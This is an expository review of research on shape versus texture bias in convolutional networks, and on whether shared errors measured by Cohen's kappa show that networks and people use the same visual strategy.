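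| ResNet-50 trained on | Shape bias | κ with people | ImageNet accuracy | Locating objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 21.4% | 0.068 | 76.1% | 70.7 |
| Stylised images | 81.4% | 0.195 | 60.2% | 70.6 |
| Both | 34.7% | 0.098 | 74.6% | 74.0 |
| Both, then photographs | 20.5% | 0.066 | 76.7% | 75.1 |

The shape-bias and κ values come from the supplement to the 2020 study by Geirhos and colleagues, which does not match them to individual networks. Two networks are recognisable from their scores, and the table is based on the assumption that the extra training on photographs produced the lowest shape bias.

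The 2018 paper attributes the better object location to shape-based features, but the table suggests otherwise. The network with by far the strongest shape bias located objects no better than the ordinary one. The network that located objects best had trained on stylised images and kept the benefit of that training, even though its shape bias was no stronger than the ordinary network's.

Robustness may not depend on a strong shape bias either. The network trained on both kinds of image still had a shape bias of only about 35 percent, but it improved on 13 of 15 common types of corruption, such as snow, fog and motion blur, and its overall corruption error fell from 76.7 to 69.3.

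Error consistency (κ), in contrast, followed shape bias closely. The supplement concludes that networks that rely on shape make more human-like errors. But part of this link comes from the test itself. The κ values come from cue-conflict images, on which only the shape answer counts as correct, and the ordinary ResNet-50 gives that answer so rarely that its κ cannot exceed about 0.12. A network that gave it half of the time could reach 0.45. A higher κ may therefore mean only that the network names shapes more often, not that it gets the same shapes wrong as people do. Silhouettes would be a better test, because the correct answer does not depend on which cue the network prefers.

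### Cropping, colour and noise

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) looked for the source of the texture preference in ordinary training. They first tested whether CNNs learn texture more easily than shape. One test used large letters made of small copies of another letter, such as an H built from little Fs. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to identify the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet needed fewer images and less training to learn the large letter. The preference therefore seems to come from training on ImageNet rather than from CNNs being unable to learn shape.

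One cause of texture bias is random cropping, a standard technique in which the network trains on enlarged pieces of photographs. A piece may cover as little as 8 percent of the original. A random piece of a cat photograph often lacks the cat's outline but usually contains fur. Using central crops instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5 to 28.4 percent but lowered its ImageNet accuracy by about 6 percentage points.

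They then returned to random crops and altered the training photographs in other simple ways, adding one change at a time:

| Training | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| + blur | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| + larger crops | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
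| + more frequent alterations | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| + longer training | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

The final network classified images by shape more often than by texture, although its training included no stylised images. Most of its improvement on sketches came from distorting colours during training. After that step, shape bias rose by another 36 percentage points but accuracy on sketches rose by only 2.4, even though one might expect relying on shape to help a lot with sketches, which have almost no texture. The network was also getting worse at ordinary photographs by then, which may have hidden some of the benefit.

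Altering the training images affected shape bias more than changing the training objective did. SimCLR trains a network without labels to recognise that two altered versions of a photograph show the same thing. A ResNet-50 trained this way had a shape bias of 37.0 percent, compared with 21.9 percent for one trained with labels. But when Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with labels on images altered in the same way, its shape bias reached 40.4 percent.

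The 2021 benchmark of Geirhos and colleagues shows the same for robustness. SimCLR networks coped unusually well with noise and low contrast, and so did networks trained with labels on the same alterations. But the SimCLR networks did not make more human-like errors. Like the other networks trained without labels, they had a lower κ with people than the ordinary ResNet-50.

In most of the comparisons by Hermann and colleagues, architecture affected shape bias less than the alterations did. Replacing ResNet-50's convolutions with a form of attention, in which nearby positions exchange information, left its shape bias at about 20 percent. CORnet-S, the network modelled on the brain, also scored about 20 percent, though the related CORnet-R reached 37 percent. These tests predate vision transformers, which generally have a higher shape bias than CNNs, so the results may understate the effect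 of architecture.

The study also explains how a network's preference might change without its perception improving. The researchers froze a ResNet-50 and trained a simple classifier to read the shape in a cue-conflict image from the network's last convolutional layer. The classifier was right for 66 percent of images, whereas the network itself named the shape in only 16 percent. The layer already held much of the information about shape, but the network's final stage gave more weight to texture. Training that only shifts this weighting would raise shape bias but would not help with images that require better perception of the whole object. This fits the results of Doshi and colleagues, who found that networks solved visual anagrams little or no better after training that favoured shape.

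### Adversarial training

Adversarial training has an even more mixed effect. In the 2021 benchmark, Geirhos and colleagues found that it raised ResNet-50's shape bias and its error consistency (κ) with people. But stronger adversarial training also made the network more vulnerable to random distortions.

"Robustness" can therefore refer to different abilities. Resistance to tiny alterations designed to fool a network does not carry over to large changes not designed to fool it, such as rotation.

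Stylised training and adversarial training both raised ResNet-50's shape bias well above 50 percent, but stylised training made the network more tolerant of random distortions, while adversarial training made it less tolerant. Shape bias alone therefore can't determine how well a network copes with distortion. Something else about the training must matter, plausibly the variety of its images.

### A simulated childhood

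A newborn's vision is blurred, low in contrast and almost colourless, and it takes years to mature. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks benefit from a similar start. They combined decades of measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 and used them to alter each training image according to the network's simulated age.

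The first alteration is blur, which decreases as visual acuity improves. The second removes faint detail. A computer splits the image into patterns of different fineness, called frequency components, and deletes those weaker than a threshold T:

T = P × β × (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1)

Here P is the strength of the strongest component in the image, t is the age in months, and C is contrast sensitivity at that age, on a scale from 0 to 1. The settings β and λ control how high the threshold starts and how quickly it falls. The third alteration mixes a greyscale version of the image with the original:

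image = (1 − S) × greyscale + S × colour

where S rises from 0 at birth to 1 in adulthood.

The researchers tried 48 combinations of settings on a small image collection, then used three of them, without further adjustment, to train ResNet-50 on 1.5 million photographs. With ordinary training, the network had a shape bias of 34 percent and an accuracy of 63 percent. The combination that favoured accuracy raised these to 70 and 65 percent. A compromise combination gave a shape bias of 83 percent but lowered accuracy by about 4 points, and the one that favoured shape gave a shape bias of 90 percent, close to the human score. Eight other architectures, including vision transformers, also became more shape-biased.

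Two control experiments narrow down the cause. In one, the network received the same range of alterations in random order instead of from infancy to adulthood. It ended up less shape-biased, so the order matters as well as the variety. The other control used the three alterations separately and in combination:

| Alterations during training | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| Blur | 41% |
| Blur and colour | 44% |
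| Contrast | 73% |
| All three | 85% |

Contrast had a much larger effect than blur, which earlier studies had concentrated on. The researchers argue that strong components mostly carry an object's overall structure and weak ones mostly carry texture, so deleting the weak ones removes mostly texture.

Training with blur alone made the network better at recognising some kinds of blurred images, even though its shape bias hardly changed. The improvement is unsurprising given the training, but it means that a network can gain some robustness without a strong shape bias.

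With all three alterations, the network was more accurate on every type of distortion in the study. When the distortion was more severe, it was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network on images with noise, blur or bad weather, and three to four times as accurate on images with defects such as pixelation. The gains on blur again come partly from training on blur, so the gains on noise and snow, which the training did not include, are more impressive.

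Lu and colleagues also used pictures of scenes whose elements form a hidden shape. The ordinary ResNet-50 recognised the shape in 8.7 percent of them. A ResNet-50 trained on stylised images recognised it in 14.3 percent, even though stylised training produces a high shape bias. The version trained with the setting that favoured shape reached 36.2 percent, ahead of two models that have since been replaced, Gemini 2.0 Flash (21.2 percent) and GPT-4o (15.2 percent). People find these shapes easily, so even the best network was far from human performance.

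Of the interventions described here, the simulated childhood comes closest to improving everything. Cue use, recognition of hidden shapes and tolerance of distortion all became more human-like. But the main results do not compare errors image by image, so they do not show whether these networks also fail on the same images as people.

On the cue-conflict images, children aged four to six had an average shape bias of 88 percent, not far below the adult score of 96 percent, so people prefer shape long before their vision has fully matured. The network with the compromise setting also became strongly shape-biased early, at a simulated age of about 20 months, and Lu and colleagues point out that children prefer shape by around the age of two. This match in timing is weak evidence, because the researchers chose how many months each pass through the training images represented (one, two or four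 in the three main versions).

Lu and colleagues also cite children born with cataracts, who can have lasting trouble recognising how parts are arranged even after surgery restores their sight. The researchers suspect that missing the early stages of normal vision is to blame. But these children also went without any clear vision for a time, which could cause the problem by itself.

### Training networks on the regions people find informative

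Researchers can show a network which parts of an image people consider important, instead of altering the image. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, used maps from an online game called ClickMe. The player marks the parts of a photograph that seem most useful for recognising the object, and a neural network tries to name the object from those parts alone. Averaging the players' marks gives a map of each pixel's importance. The game produced maps for 196,499 ImageNet photographs. Players mostly marked the faces of animals and the functional parts of tools, such as the blade of a shovel.

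The researchers mapped how much a network's output would change if each pixel changed slightly. They correlated this map with the human one and divided the result by the correlation between two halves of the human players, which was 0.66. A score of 100 percent would mean that the network's map matches the human one as well as people's maps match one another.

None of the 84 networks came close. DenseNet-121 scored highest, at 38 percent. ConvNeXt, the most accurate network in the study, classified 86 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly but scored only 22 percent. BagNet-33 had the same score, though it classified only 63 percent of the photographs correctly. Only half of the networks did better than a single average map, which mainly reflected people's tendency to mark the centre of a photograph.

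The team then trained four networks to match the human maps as well as classify the images. In simplified form, training minimised

classification error + λ × Σ (difference between the human and network maps)

where the sum runs over several versions of the maps, from fine to coarse, and λ sets how much the maps count. This raised a vision transformer's agreement with the human maps from 28.7 to 72.6 percent, and its ImageNet accuracy improved by 4 percent.

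The training aimed to make the maps more similar, so their increased similarity is unsurprising. A network's map also shows only how the network responds to tiny changes in pixels, not how much accuracy it would lose if a region of the image were removed.

A second experiment gave better evidence that retraining had changed how the transformer used images. In it, 199 people saw photographs in which only the most important 1 to 100 percent of the pixels were visible. They had 550 milliseconds to view each picture and decide whether it contained an animal. The researchers plotted how quickly accuracy rose for people and for the networks as more of the picture became visible. The retrained transformer followed the human curve much more closely than the original did, although it had not been trained on this task.

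Among the networks without special training, BagNet-33 came closest to people in this second experiment. But it cannot combine distant parts of an object, and it failed on nearly all of the visual anagrams. A network can therefore turn important regions into decisions at a human-like rate without using overall shape as people do.

### Accuracy and likeness to people

Fel and colleagues found that, beyond a certain point, more accurate networks had less human-like maps. *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (Linsley and Serre, 2023) gives the example of a vision transformer that recognised a hare partly by the grass around it, while people relied almost entirely on its head.

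*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports the same reversal in recordings from monkeys' brains. Up to about 70 percent accuracy on ImageNet, more accurate networks better predicted how neurons in a late visual area respond to pictures. Beyond that, the best predictions got worse as accuracy rose. Both trends describe the most brain-like models at each level of accuracy, so they do not mean that every more accurate model is less brain-like. In a second set of recordings, EVA-02, a 2023 model that outperformed people on a version of ImageNet, predicted the neurons' responses no better than a small network from 2019.

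The researchers infer that networks now reach high accuracy with strategies that differ from those of primates. Fel and colleagues had noted that some of the extra accuracy might come from shortcuts specific to ImageNet, such as backgrounds that often accompany an object. In that case, the decline would be evidence more about ImageNet than about accurate vision in general.

The same 2025 paper also notes that networks' errors have become more like people's, citing the κ studies. These trends can coexist because they come from different measures and images. The importance maps describe ordinary photographs, while the κ studies use silhouettes, noise and other unusual images. Even there, accuracy and κ rose together on only five of the 17 image sets in the 2021 benchmark.

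Linsley and colleagues report that training on human maps also made the networks better at predicting the responses of monkey neurons and made their sensitivity to adversarial alterations more human-like. Linsley and Serre argue from the success of this training that data and training objectives, not architecture, cause the mismatch with human vision. That success shows that existing architectures can come much closer to human vision, but it doesn't show that architecture is irrelevant.

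*Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues, 2026) found that architecture had a clear effect among models trained on the same pictures and texts. The study compared where 49 people and four captioning models directed their attention. The models combined two kinds of image encoder with two kinds of text decoder. Those with an LSTM, an older type of decoder, agreed with people 81 to 89 percent as well as people agreed with each other, compared with only 47 to 74 percent for those with a transformer decoder. However, transformer decoders were closer to people in how narrowly they focused, so being humanlike in one aspect of attention did not guarantee being humanlike in another.

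### Why different networks make the same errors

Networks with different architectures often fail on the same images, and Geirhos and colleagues suggest that shortcuts explain this. If a cue such as fur predicts the label in the training photographs, any sufficiently flexible network can learn it. The networks that do will all go wrong on images where the cue is missing or misleading. People learned from different experience, so they may not make the same errors.

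The hypothesis makes two predictions. Two networks with the same architecture should agree less if they learned from different images than two architectures that learned from the same images. And ResNet-50 should agree more with another flexible network, such as a vision transformer, than with a restricted one that cannot learn all the same shortcuts. The team tested the first prediction with a ResNet-50 trained on stylised images and the second with BagNet-9. The table gives each network's κ with an ordinary ResNet-50:

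| Image set | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 trained on stylised images | Small ViT | BagNet-9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Stylised images | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| Line drawings | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Silhouettes | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.14 |
| Cue-conflict images | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

Both predictions hold on all five sets, but by very different margins. Some of the largest differences are hard to interpret, because accuracy limits κ. The ordinary ResNet-50 recognised only 14 percent of the line drawings. If the version trained on stylised images recognised, say, 60 percent, the κ between the two could not exceed 0.2, even if the stylised version recognised every drawing the ordinary one did.

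Changing the training images made almost no difference on silhouettes. Silhouettes contain no texture, so both versions of ResNet-50 had to rely on outlines. Their agreement may reflect which outlines are hard to recognise, or something about the architecture, more than any texture shortcut. The two versions also shared much of their training, since the stylised images were repainted ImageNet photographs with the same labels, and Geirhos and colleagues began the stylised training from a network already trained on the originals.

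BagNet-9 came close to the vision transformer only on cue-conflict images. The researchers see this as a possible weakness of the hypothesis, but it could also support the hypothesis, because cue-conflict images have plenty of texture and a network limited to tiny patches can learn a texture shortcut as well as any other. On silhouettes, where texture doesn't help, BagNet-9 and ResNet-50 had little in common.

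The tests are good evidence that training images influence which errors a network makes, but weaker evidence that shortcuts are responsible, because networks that learn from the same photographs also share labels, mislabelled pictures and easy examples. A more direct test would remove one known shortcut from the training images and change nothing else, as in the toy problem with stars and moons. If the hypothesis is right, different networks should then stop making the errors that this shortcut caused.

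## Whether shared errors show a shared strategy

Geirhos and colleagues (2020) argue that two systems with similar strategies must make similar errors, but that similar errors don't prove similar strategies. In the same paper, they take an error consistency (κ) of 0 to indicate independent strategies and a positive κ to indicate similar ones. Their principle doesn't support the claim about positive values. A simple calculation shows that the claim about zero also fails if observers are noisy, as people are.

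### Identical observers with a low κ

Suppose two observers recognise objects by shape in exactly the same way. They see a set of images, half of them clear and half so faint that outlines and surfaces are both hard to see. Each observer is right 95 percent of the time on the clear images and 55 percent on the faint ones. Their errors are random and independent, so one may misidentify a faint bear that the other gets right.

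Suppose two observers use the same strategy but make errors independently on each image. Half the images are clear, and each observer classifies 95 percent of them correctly. The other half are faint, and each observer classifies 55 percent of them correctly. The observers are both right or both wrong on 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905 of the clear images and 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505 of the faint ones, or 0.705 overall. Each is right 75 percent of the time, so chance agreement is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, is (0.705 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625), or about 0.21. This value is typical for a person and a standard network in the 2021 benchmark, even though these two observers use the same strategy.

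One of them could be replaced by an observer who relies on texture. Fading hides texture as well as shape, so this observer could also be right 95 percent of the time on clear images and 55 percent on faint ones. The calculation would then be the same, and κ would again be about 0.21.

If every image were equally hard, and both shape observers were right 75 percent of the time on each, their κ would be 0.

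| Pair | Accuracy on each half of the images | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Two shape observers | 95% and 55% | 0.21 |
| A shape observer and a texture observer | 95% and 55% | 0.21 |
| Two shape observers, all images equally hard | 75% and 75% | 0 |

A low κ, even 0, therefore doesn't show that two strategies differ, and a positive κ doesn't show that they are similar. Similar strategies can be assumed to produce similar errors only when the observers have no noise. Two identical observers who always respond to an image in the same way will make exactly the same errors.

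Unlike standard networks, people sometimes give a different answer when they see the same image again. In *The neural network RTNet exhibits the signatures of human perceptual decision-making* (2024), Rafiei, Shekhar and Rahnev showed 60 people 480 handwritten digits covered in visual noise, each twice. On average, people changed their answer for 36 percent of the images. They did so more often when the image was harder or when they had to hurry. The figure would be lower for clear photographs of objects, but researchers who compare errors deliberately use images that are hard to recognise.

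### Shared difficulty as a common cause

In the example, the shape observer and the texture observer have a positive κ because the same images are faint for both. Geirhos and colleagues mention a general principle from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach that explains this. If two things are correlated, there must be at least an indirect causal link between them, even if neither causes the other. Here the link is the contrast of the image.

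κ doesn't distinguish between sources of shared difficulty. Two observers may find an image hard because they both rely on a cue that it lacks, or because it contains little information of any kind.

*Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks* (2024) raises this possibility for a different kind of behaviour. People and CNNs responded in the same way when the researchers changed the energy of the stimuli, roughly the strength of the visual signal. According to the paper, this similarity may come from the stimulus itself, not from a mechanism inherent to the network.

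Researchers can remove some shared causes of error by comparing equally degraded images. The 2021 benchmark does this by calculating κ separately for each level of a distortion. In the example, κ would be 0 for both pairs, because each half contains images of equal difficulty. This removes the misleading agreement between the shape and texture observers, but κ still doesn't distinguish them from two identical observers. Even within one level of a real distortion, some images are harder than others, such as the bottle seen from above.

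The specific wrong answers observers give may help show whether they share a strategy. An observer that relies on shape might mistake a faint knife for a bottle, which is also long and narrow, whereas one that relies on texture might mistake it for a car, which is also made of shiny metal. Misclassification agreement could reflect this difference, although an ambiguous image can also lead observers with different strategies to the same wrong answer.

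### What the human ceiling repairs

Comparing a model with the human ceiling solves part of the problem. If people behaved like the identical shape observers, their κ with one another would be 0.21. A model with a κ of 0.21 would match that ceiling, so its low κ would not be evidence of a different strategy.

But the texture observer would reach the ceiling too. Reaching it shows that a model's errors are as similar to a person's as another person's are, at least on those images. The same is true of the commercial models that reached the ceiling on silhouettes. Silhouettes rule out surface texture as the cue, but they don't show which aspects of the outline a model uses.

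A model that uses the human strategy can also fall short of the ceiling because it lacks human noise. Suppose a model always gives the shape observers' most likely answer. They are right more often than not even on the faint images, so the model is right every time. Its κ with them is 0, as it is for any perfect observer compared with an imperfect one. Dividing this by the human ceiling would wrongly suggest that the model is nothing like a person.

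Differences between people also complicate the ceiling. Two people may disagree because of random slips or because they see the images differently. Showing each person the same images twice would help to separate these causes. If people agreed with their own earlier answers much more than with other people's, random slips alone would not explain the disagreement. People might remember some of their earlier answers, so the test would need many images or a long gap between sessions.

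### From matching behaviour to mechanism

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, examine the logic of moving from a match to a shared mechanism. They find that many papers argue roughly as follows:

- If a model correlates with human behaviour or brain data, then it does what humans do.
- The model correlates with such data.
- Therefore, the model does what humans do.

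The conclusion follows from the premises, but Guest and Martin doubt that anyone really believes the first premise, that a model which correlates with human data does what humans do. Very different mechanisms can turn the same inputs into the same outputs, as the two sorting algorithms do. Philosophers call this multiple realisability. The converse is more plausible: a model which does what humans do will correlate with human data. But inferring from the correlation that the model does what humans do would then be the fallacy of affirming the consequent, like concluding from a wet street that it has rained.

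Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, discuss a neural network that reproduced the rotating snakes illusion, in which a still pattern of coloured rings seems to turn. They argue that people see the movement only because of blinks and small eye movements. The network had neither, so it made a human-like error by a different mechanism.

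Guest and Martin also point out that researchers rarely apply the same logic to failures. If matching people on photographs showed that a network sees as people do, a network that matched them would not misclassify adversarial images. Networks match people on photographs and still misclassify adversarial images, so the match does not show that they see as people do. Researchers tend to conclude instead that the network needs different training or an extra component.

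Scientific arguments are rarely deductive, however, and Guest and Martin say that they don't recommend deductive rules for inductive problems. A wet street doesn't prove that it has rained, but it does make rain more likely. How much a match supports a shared strategy depends on how probable it would be if the strategies differed:

strength of evidence = probability of the match if strategies are the same / probability of the match if they differ

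In the calculation with faint images, the texture observer and the second shape observer are equally likely to produce a κ of 0.21, so this result is no evidence about which of them an experimenter has tested.

Wichmann and Geirhos partly avoid the problem by distinguishing two kinds of model. A statistical model only has to predict the right output for each input, while a mechanistic model also has to get the causes right. They think deep networks are, for now, at best statistical models of human vision, because nobody understands well enough how the networks reach their answers. But they require even a statistical model to make human-like errors, and in 2023 they judged deep networks "promising—but not yet adequate".

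Their other argument is that one could select images on which only people or only networks fail, but this works only if those failures are consistent. Suppose the two identical shape observers each saw 1,000 images. Only the first observer would be wrong on about 148 of them, and only the second on another 148 or so. On a test made from either group, one observer would score 0 percent and the other 100 percent. But if both saw the same images again, each would be right about 61 percent of the time, because the difference came only from random slips. The selected images therefore have to produce the same result with new responses.

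### When the test causes the difference

Guest and Martin warn against reading too much into similarities, and Firestone gives the same warning about differences in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). Competence is what a system knows or can do, and performance is how it behaves in a given test. Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in linguistics. For example, someone who says "I swimmed yesterday" usually knows the right form and has made a slip.

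Psychologists who study infants distinguish what babies know from what they can do. Babies drop their toys, which could mean that they know nothing about gravity or just that they have poor control of their hands. But they look longer at an object that floats without support, which suggests that they expected it to fall.

Firestone recommends similar care in comparing people and machines. Researchers can give machines human limits, give people the limits of machines, or adapt the task to each. As an example of the first approach, he cites Elsayed and colleagues, who made adversarial images with a model of the human retina in front of their networks, so that an alteration had to survive human-like blurring to fool the networks. The surviving alterations added visible dog-like features to a picture of a cat, and people who saw it briefly often called it a dog. Part of the apparent difference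 between people and networks had therefore come from the limits of the human eye.

Wichmann and Geirhos draw a narrower conclusion from the same experiment. It used pairs of similar categories, such as dogs and cats or cabbage and broccoli, and people were right only about 75 percent of the time even before the images were altered. They conjecture that changing each pixel by up to 1 percent of its brightness range could never make people call a banana a crocodile, though it can make a ResNet-50 do so. How the eye works may therefore explain why some alterations don't affect people, but not why networks are so easy to fool.

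Zhou and Firestone gave people a machine's limits by having them choose from a network's labels, though Dujmović and colleagues found much weaker agreement between people and the network in the same data. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites work by Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank showing that extra demands in a task can hide what a model is able to do. A newer model, such as a vision-language model that has to answer with a letter from a list, might recognise the object and still choose the wrong letter.

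Firestone also criticises Brain-Score for ignoring such limits. He argues that a small child would almost certainly get a low behavioural score despite having a human brain.

The distinction between competence and performance can be misused, because almost any difference could be blamed on some limit in the test. That explanation is convincing only if the difference shrinks once researchers remove the limit. Competence also does not settle which strategy a system uses. Firestone infers that CNNs could use shape all along, because ResNet-50 became shape-biased after training on stylised images. But that training changed the network's weights, so it shows what the architecture can learn, not what the original network could do. Hermann and colleagues provide better evidence of a hidden ability, because they trained a classifier to read shape from an unchanged ResNet-50. Even so, a claim about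 strategy is about which information the network uses, and ResNet-50 usually relied on texture.

### A gap that came from the procedure

Funke and colleagues tested whether a well-known difference between people and machines would survive a fairer comparison. In 2016, Shimon Ullman and others had repeatedly cropped photographs or lowered their resolution until most people could no longer recognise the object. Recognition did not decline gradually. It fell sharply from one small crop to the next, and the researchers called the size of this fall the recognition gap:

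recognition gap = share correct on the smallest recognisable crop − share correct on the next, unrecognisable crop

If 90 percent of people recognise one crop and 20 percent recognise a slightly smaller one, the gap is 70 percentage points. On the same crops, the gap was much smaller for machines than for people. Ullman's team concluded that human vision uses features and processes that the machines lacked.

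But the crops came from a search for the point at which people fail, and there was no reason for machines to fail at the same point. Funke and colleagues therefore repeated the search with a network, BagNet-33, and measured its gap on the crops it had produced:

| Observer | Crops chosen for | Recognition gap |
|---|---|---|
| People | People | 0.71 |
| Machines tested by Ullman's team | People | 0.14 |
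| BagNet-33 | BagNet-33 | 0.99 |

The procedure guarantees some gap, because it stops when the network gives the correct label a probability above 0.5 for one crop and below 0.5 for all the smaller ones. The network's gap of 0.99 is also a difference between probabilities, which are often close to 0 or 1, whereas the human gap of 0.71 is a difference between shares of people. The larger gap is therefore not evidence that the network is more sensitive than people, but it does show that the small gap for machines was no proof of a fundamentally different process. People and the network still needed different parts of the picture, so they differ in the features they use.

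In the same paper, Funke and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet reached high accuracy at judging whether two abstract shapes were the same, using 28,000 training images. This weakens another supposed difference between people and networks. Junkyung Kim, Matthew Ricci and Thomas Serre had trained nine CNNs to make this judgement, and the networks stayed at or near chance. For one of the problems, even a million training images did not help, while people needed about six examples. Firestone had treated this as a deep difference because none of the usual limits seemed to explain it.

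The remaining difference is how quickly people and networks learn the task, and even this is hard to interpret. People bring a lifetime of visual experience to it, so nobody knows how many examples an inexperienced human visual system would need. Wichmann and Geirhos point out more generally that although one network's success shows that networks can learn a task, one network's failure doesn't show that they can't, because a different architecture or kind of training might still succeed.

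### Success that did not carry over

A fair comparison can also show that a network matches people's performance without sharing their strategy. Funke and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to tell whether an image contained a closed outline among several short, open lines. People are thought to do this by following the line all the way round. The network was right on 99.95 percent of new images of the same kind and people on 88 percent, a result that could easily be mistaken for evidence that the network had learned what "closed" means.

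The researchers then tested the model on 15 variations without further training. It did well with curved outlines and with no surrounding lines, but its accuracy fell to around chance when they changed the thickness or colour of the lines. People who saw white lines instead of black ones were right 91 percent of the time.

After training, BagNet-33 also got close to 90 percent right by using a shortcut, even though it can't follow a line across the picture. The surrounding lines were all made of long segments, so a short segment with a loose end usually belonged to an open outline. When the researchers shortened some of the surrounding lines, BagNet-33 failed but ResNet-50 did not, which suggests that ResNet-50 relied on something else.

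ResNet-50's pattern of successes and failures on new images ruled out two simple explanations of its strategy, a general human-like rule and BagNet-33's shortcut. Its near-perfect score on familiar images had revealed little about that strategy. Funke and colleagues don't claim to know what the strategy was. In Firestone's terms, the model might have represented closedness but been unable to apply it to lines of a different thickness.

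### Manipulating the suspected cause

*Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022) argues that the field relies too heavily on prediction. Claims that deep networks are the best models of human vision rest largely on the networks' accuracy and their ability to predict human errors and brain activity. None of these measures shows which features produce the match with humans. Bowers and colleagues want models to explain the results of experiments that manipulate one variable at a time to test a hypothesis.

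Removing a cue can distinguish strategies better than collecting more images of the same kind. In the example where κ is 0.21, an experimenter could remove only texture by turning both the clear and the faint images into silhouettes. The two shape observers would still get 95 percent of the clear images and 55 percent of the faint ones right, and their κ would still be 0.21. The texture observer would have to guess, so it would get one in sixteen right and have a κ of 0 with the others. Its accuracy alone would be enough to distinguish it from the shape observers.

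Error Statistics' *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) describes a similar test with objects made of several parts. A network seemed to do as well as people until researchers rearranged the parts, for instance by moving one from above another to below it. People then classified the object differently, but the network did not. It had apparently learned to recognise the parts, which had been enough during training. The post calls for "severe" tests, which a claim would probably fail if it were false. It also quotes Bowers and colleagues' complaint that peer review rewards experiments that highlight similarities between people and networks.

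In one of the 29 commentaries published with the article, Linsley and Serre agree that people and networks use different strategies, but they see no viable alternative to networks until another class of models can rival human performance on visual tasks. They would rather train networks on more lifelike data and with different objectives. They acknowledge that training on first-person video has brought little benefit so far, possibly because the datasets are too small.

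Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) defend networks as a general framework for psychology, arguing that they can represent so much that researchers can study human cognition as a whole while still examining individual effects. Wichmann and Geirhos believe some of the disagreement would disappear if researchers stated what a model was for, since the same network can be excellent at predicting but poor at explaining.

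Bowers and colleagues have the better argument about strategy. Neither reply shows that predicting responses to a fixed set of images can reveal which cue produced them, and Linsley and Serre themselves compared the image regions that people and networks use. But manipulations test only causes that someone has thought of, while a broad comparison of errors can reveal a difference nobody expected. A network can also reproduce a psychological effect by a different mechanism from people's, as with the rotating snakes illusion. Much of the work on deep networks already manipulates cues, for example by setting shape against texture or shuffling the pieces of an image.

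### Whether the best-fitting model is the right one

Researchers often fit several models to human data and favour the one that predicts best. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) tests this method in cases where the right answer is known. The human data were 4.5 million odd-one-out choices, each among three pictures. The candidate models were 20 vision networks with different architectures and training.

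A network doesn't make such choices by itself, so the researchers calculated how similarly it represented each pair of pictures. The more similar two pictures are, the likelier it is that the remaining one is the odd one out:

score of a = exp(similarity of b and c / T)

probability that a is the odd one out = score of a / (score of a + score of b + score of c)

The scores of b and c follow the same pattern, and T sets how random the choices are. Before calculating the similarities, the researchers multiplied each network's representation by a table of weights fitted to the human choices. A network with 1,000 units in the relevant layer would have a million of these weights. The researchers also set T so that each network's choices were as variable as people's.

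They then used one fitted network at a time to generate artificial "human" choices. They fitted all 20 networks, including the one that had generated the choices, to these data from scratch and tested how well each predicted new choices. If the method worked, the network that had generated the data should have predicted best. They repeated this 600 times for each amount of data.

More data helped, but even with millions of choices, the method ranked the right network first less than 80 percent of the time. Guessing would have been right 5 percent of the time, so the method was informative, but more data would not have removed the remaining errors. These errors were systematic, with some networks tending to rank first on data that others had produced. The researchers attribute this mainly to the fitting, which changed how the networks' representations were organised, and to differences in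 how many independent dimensions the fitted representations used.

The test was easier than real research in one respect, because the correct model was always among the candidates. No existing network is likely to work exactly as people do, so the model that best fits human data may simply be the most adaptable of several wrong ones.

The result doesn't apply directly to κ, which involves no fitting to human answers. According to the paper, a model is unlikely to predict human data well by chance without such fitting. However, the calculation with shape and texture observers is a small recovery test of the same kind, and κ fails it because another shape observer and the texture observer would tie for first place if the shape observer generated the "human" data. Shared difficulty, as well as chance, can make a wrong model do well. Before an experiment, researchers could run recovery tests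 for κ with simulated observers to check whether their images can distinguish the strategies of interest.

### How much detail "the same strategy" covers

Whether two systems share a strategy also depends on how detailed the description of the strategy is. Geirhos and colleagues use "strategy" to mean the algorithm, setting aside the physical differences between a brain and a computer. "Recognises objects by shape" is a very coarse description of an algorithm, and would cover both someone who sees the whole outline of a hammer and a network that detects only its claw. If the description included every intermediate step, even two people might not share a strategy.

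Some seemingly important differences between models and brains may concern only the hardware. Wichmann and Geirhos point out that any recurrent network that runs for a limited time can be "unrolled" into a longer network without feedback that performs the same computations. We therefore can't tell whether a system shares a person's strategy at the level of computation just from whether it has recurrent connections. Recurrence still matters for explaining how a brain saves space and energy.

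A claim that a model and humans share a strategy should specify what they share, for instance that both use the arrangement of an object's parts. The claim should be detailed enough that an experiment could contradict it, but not so detailed that two people would count as using different strategies.

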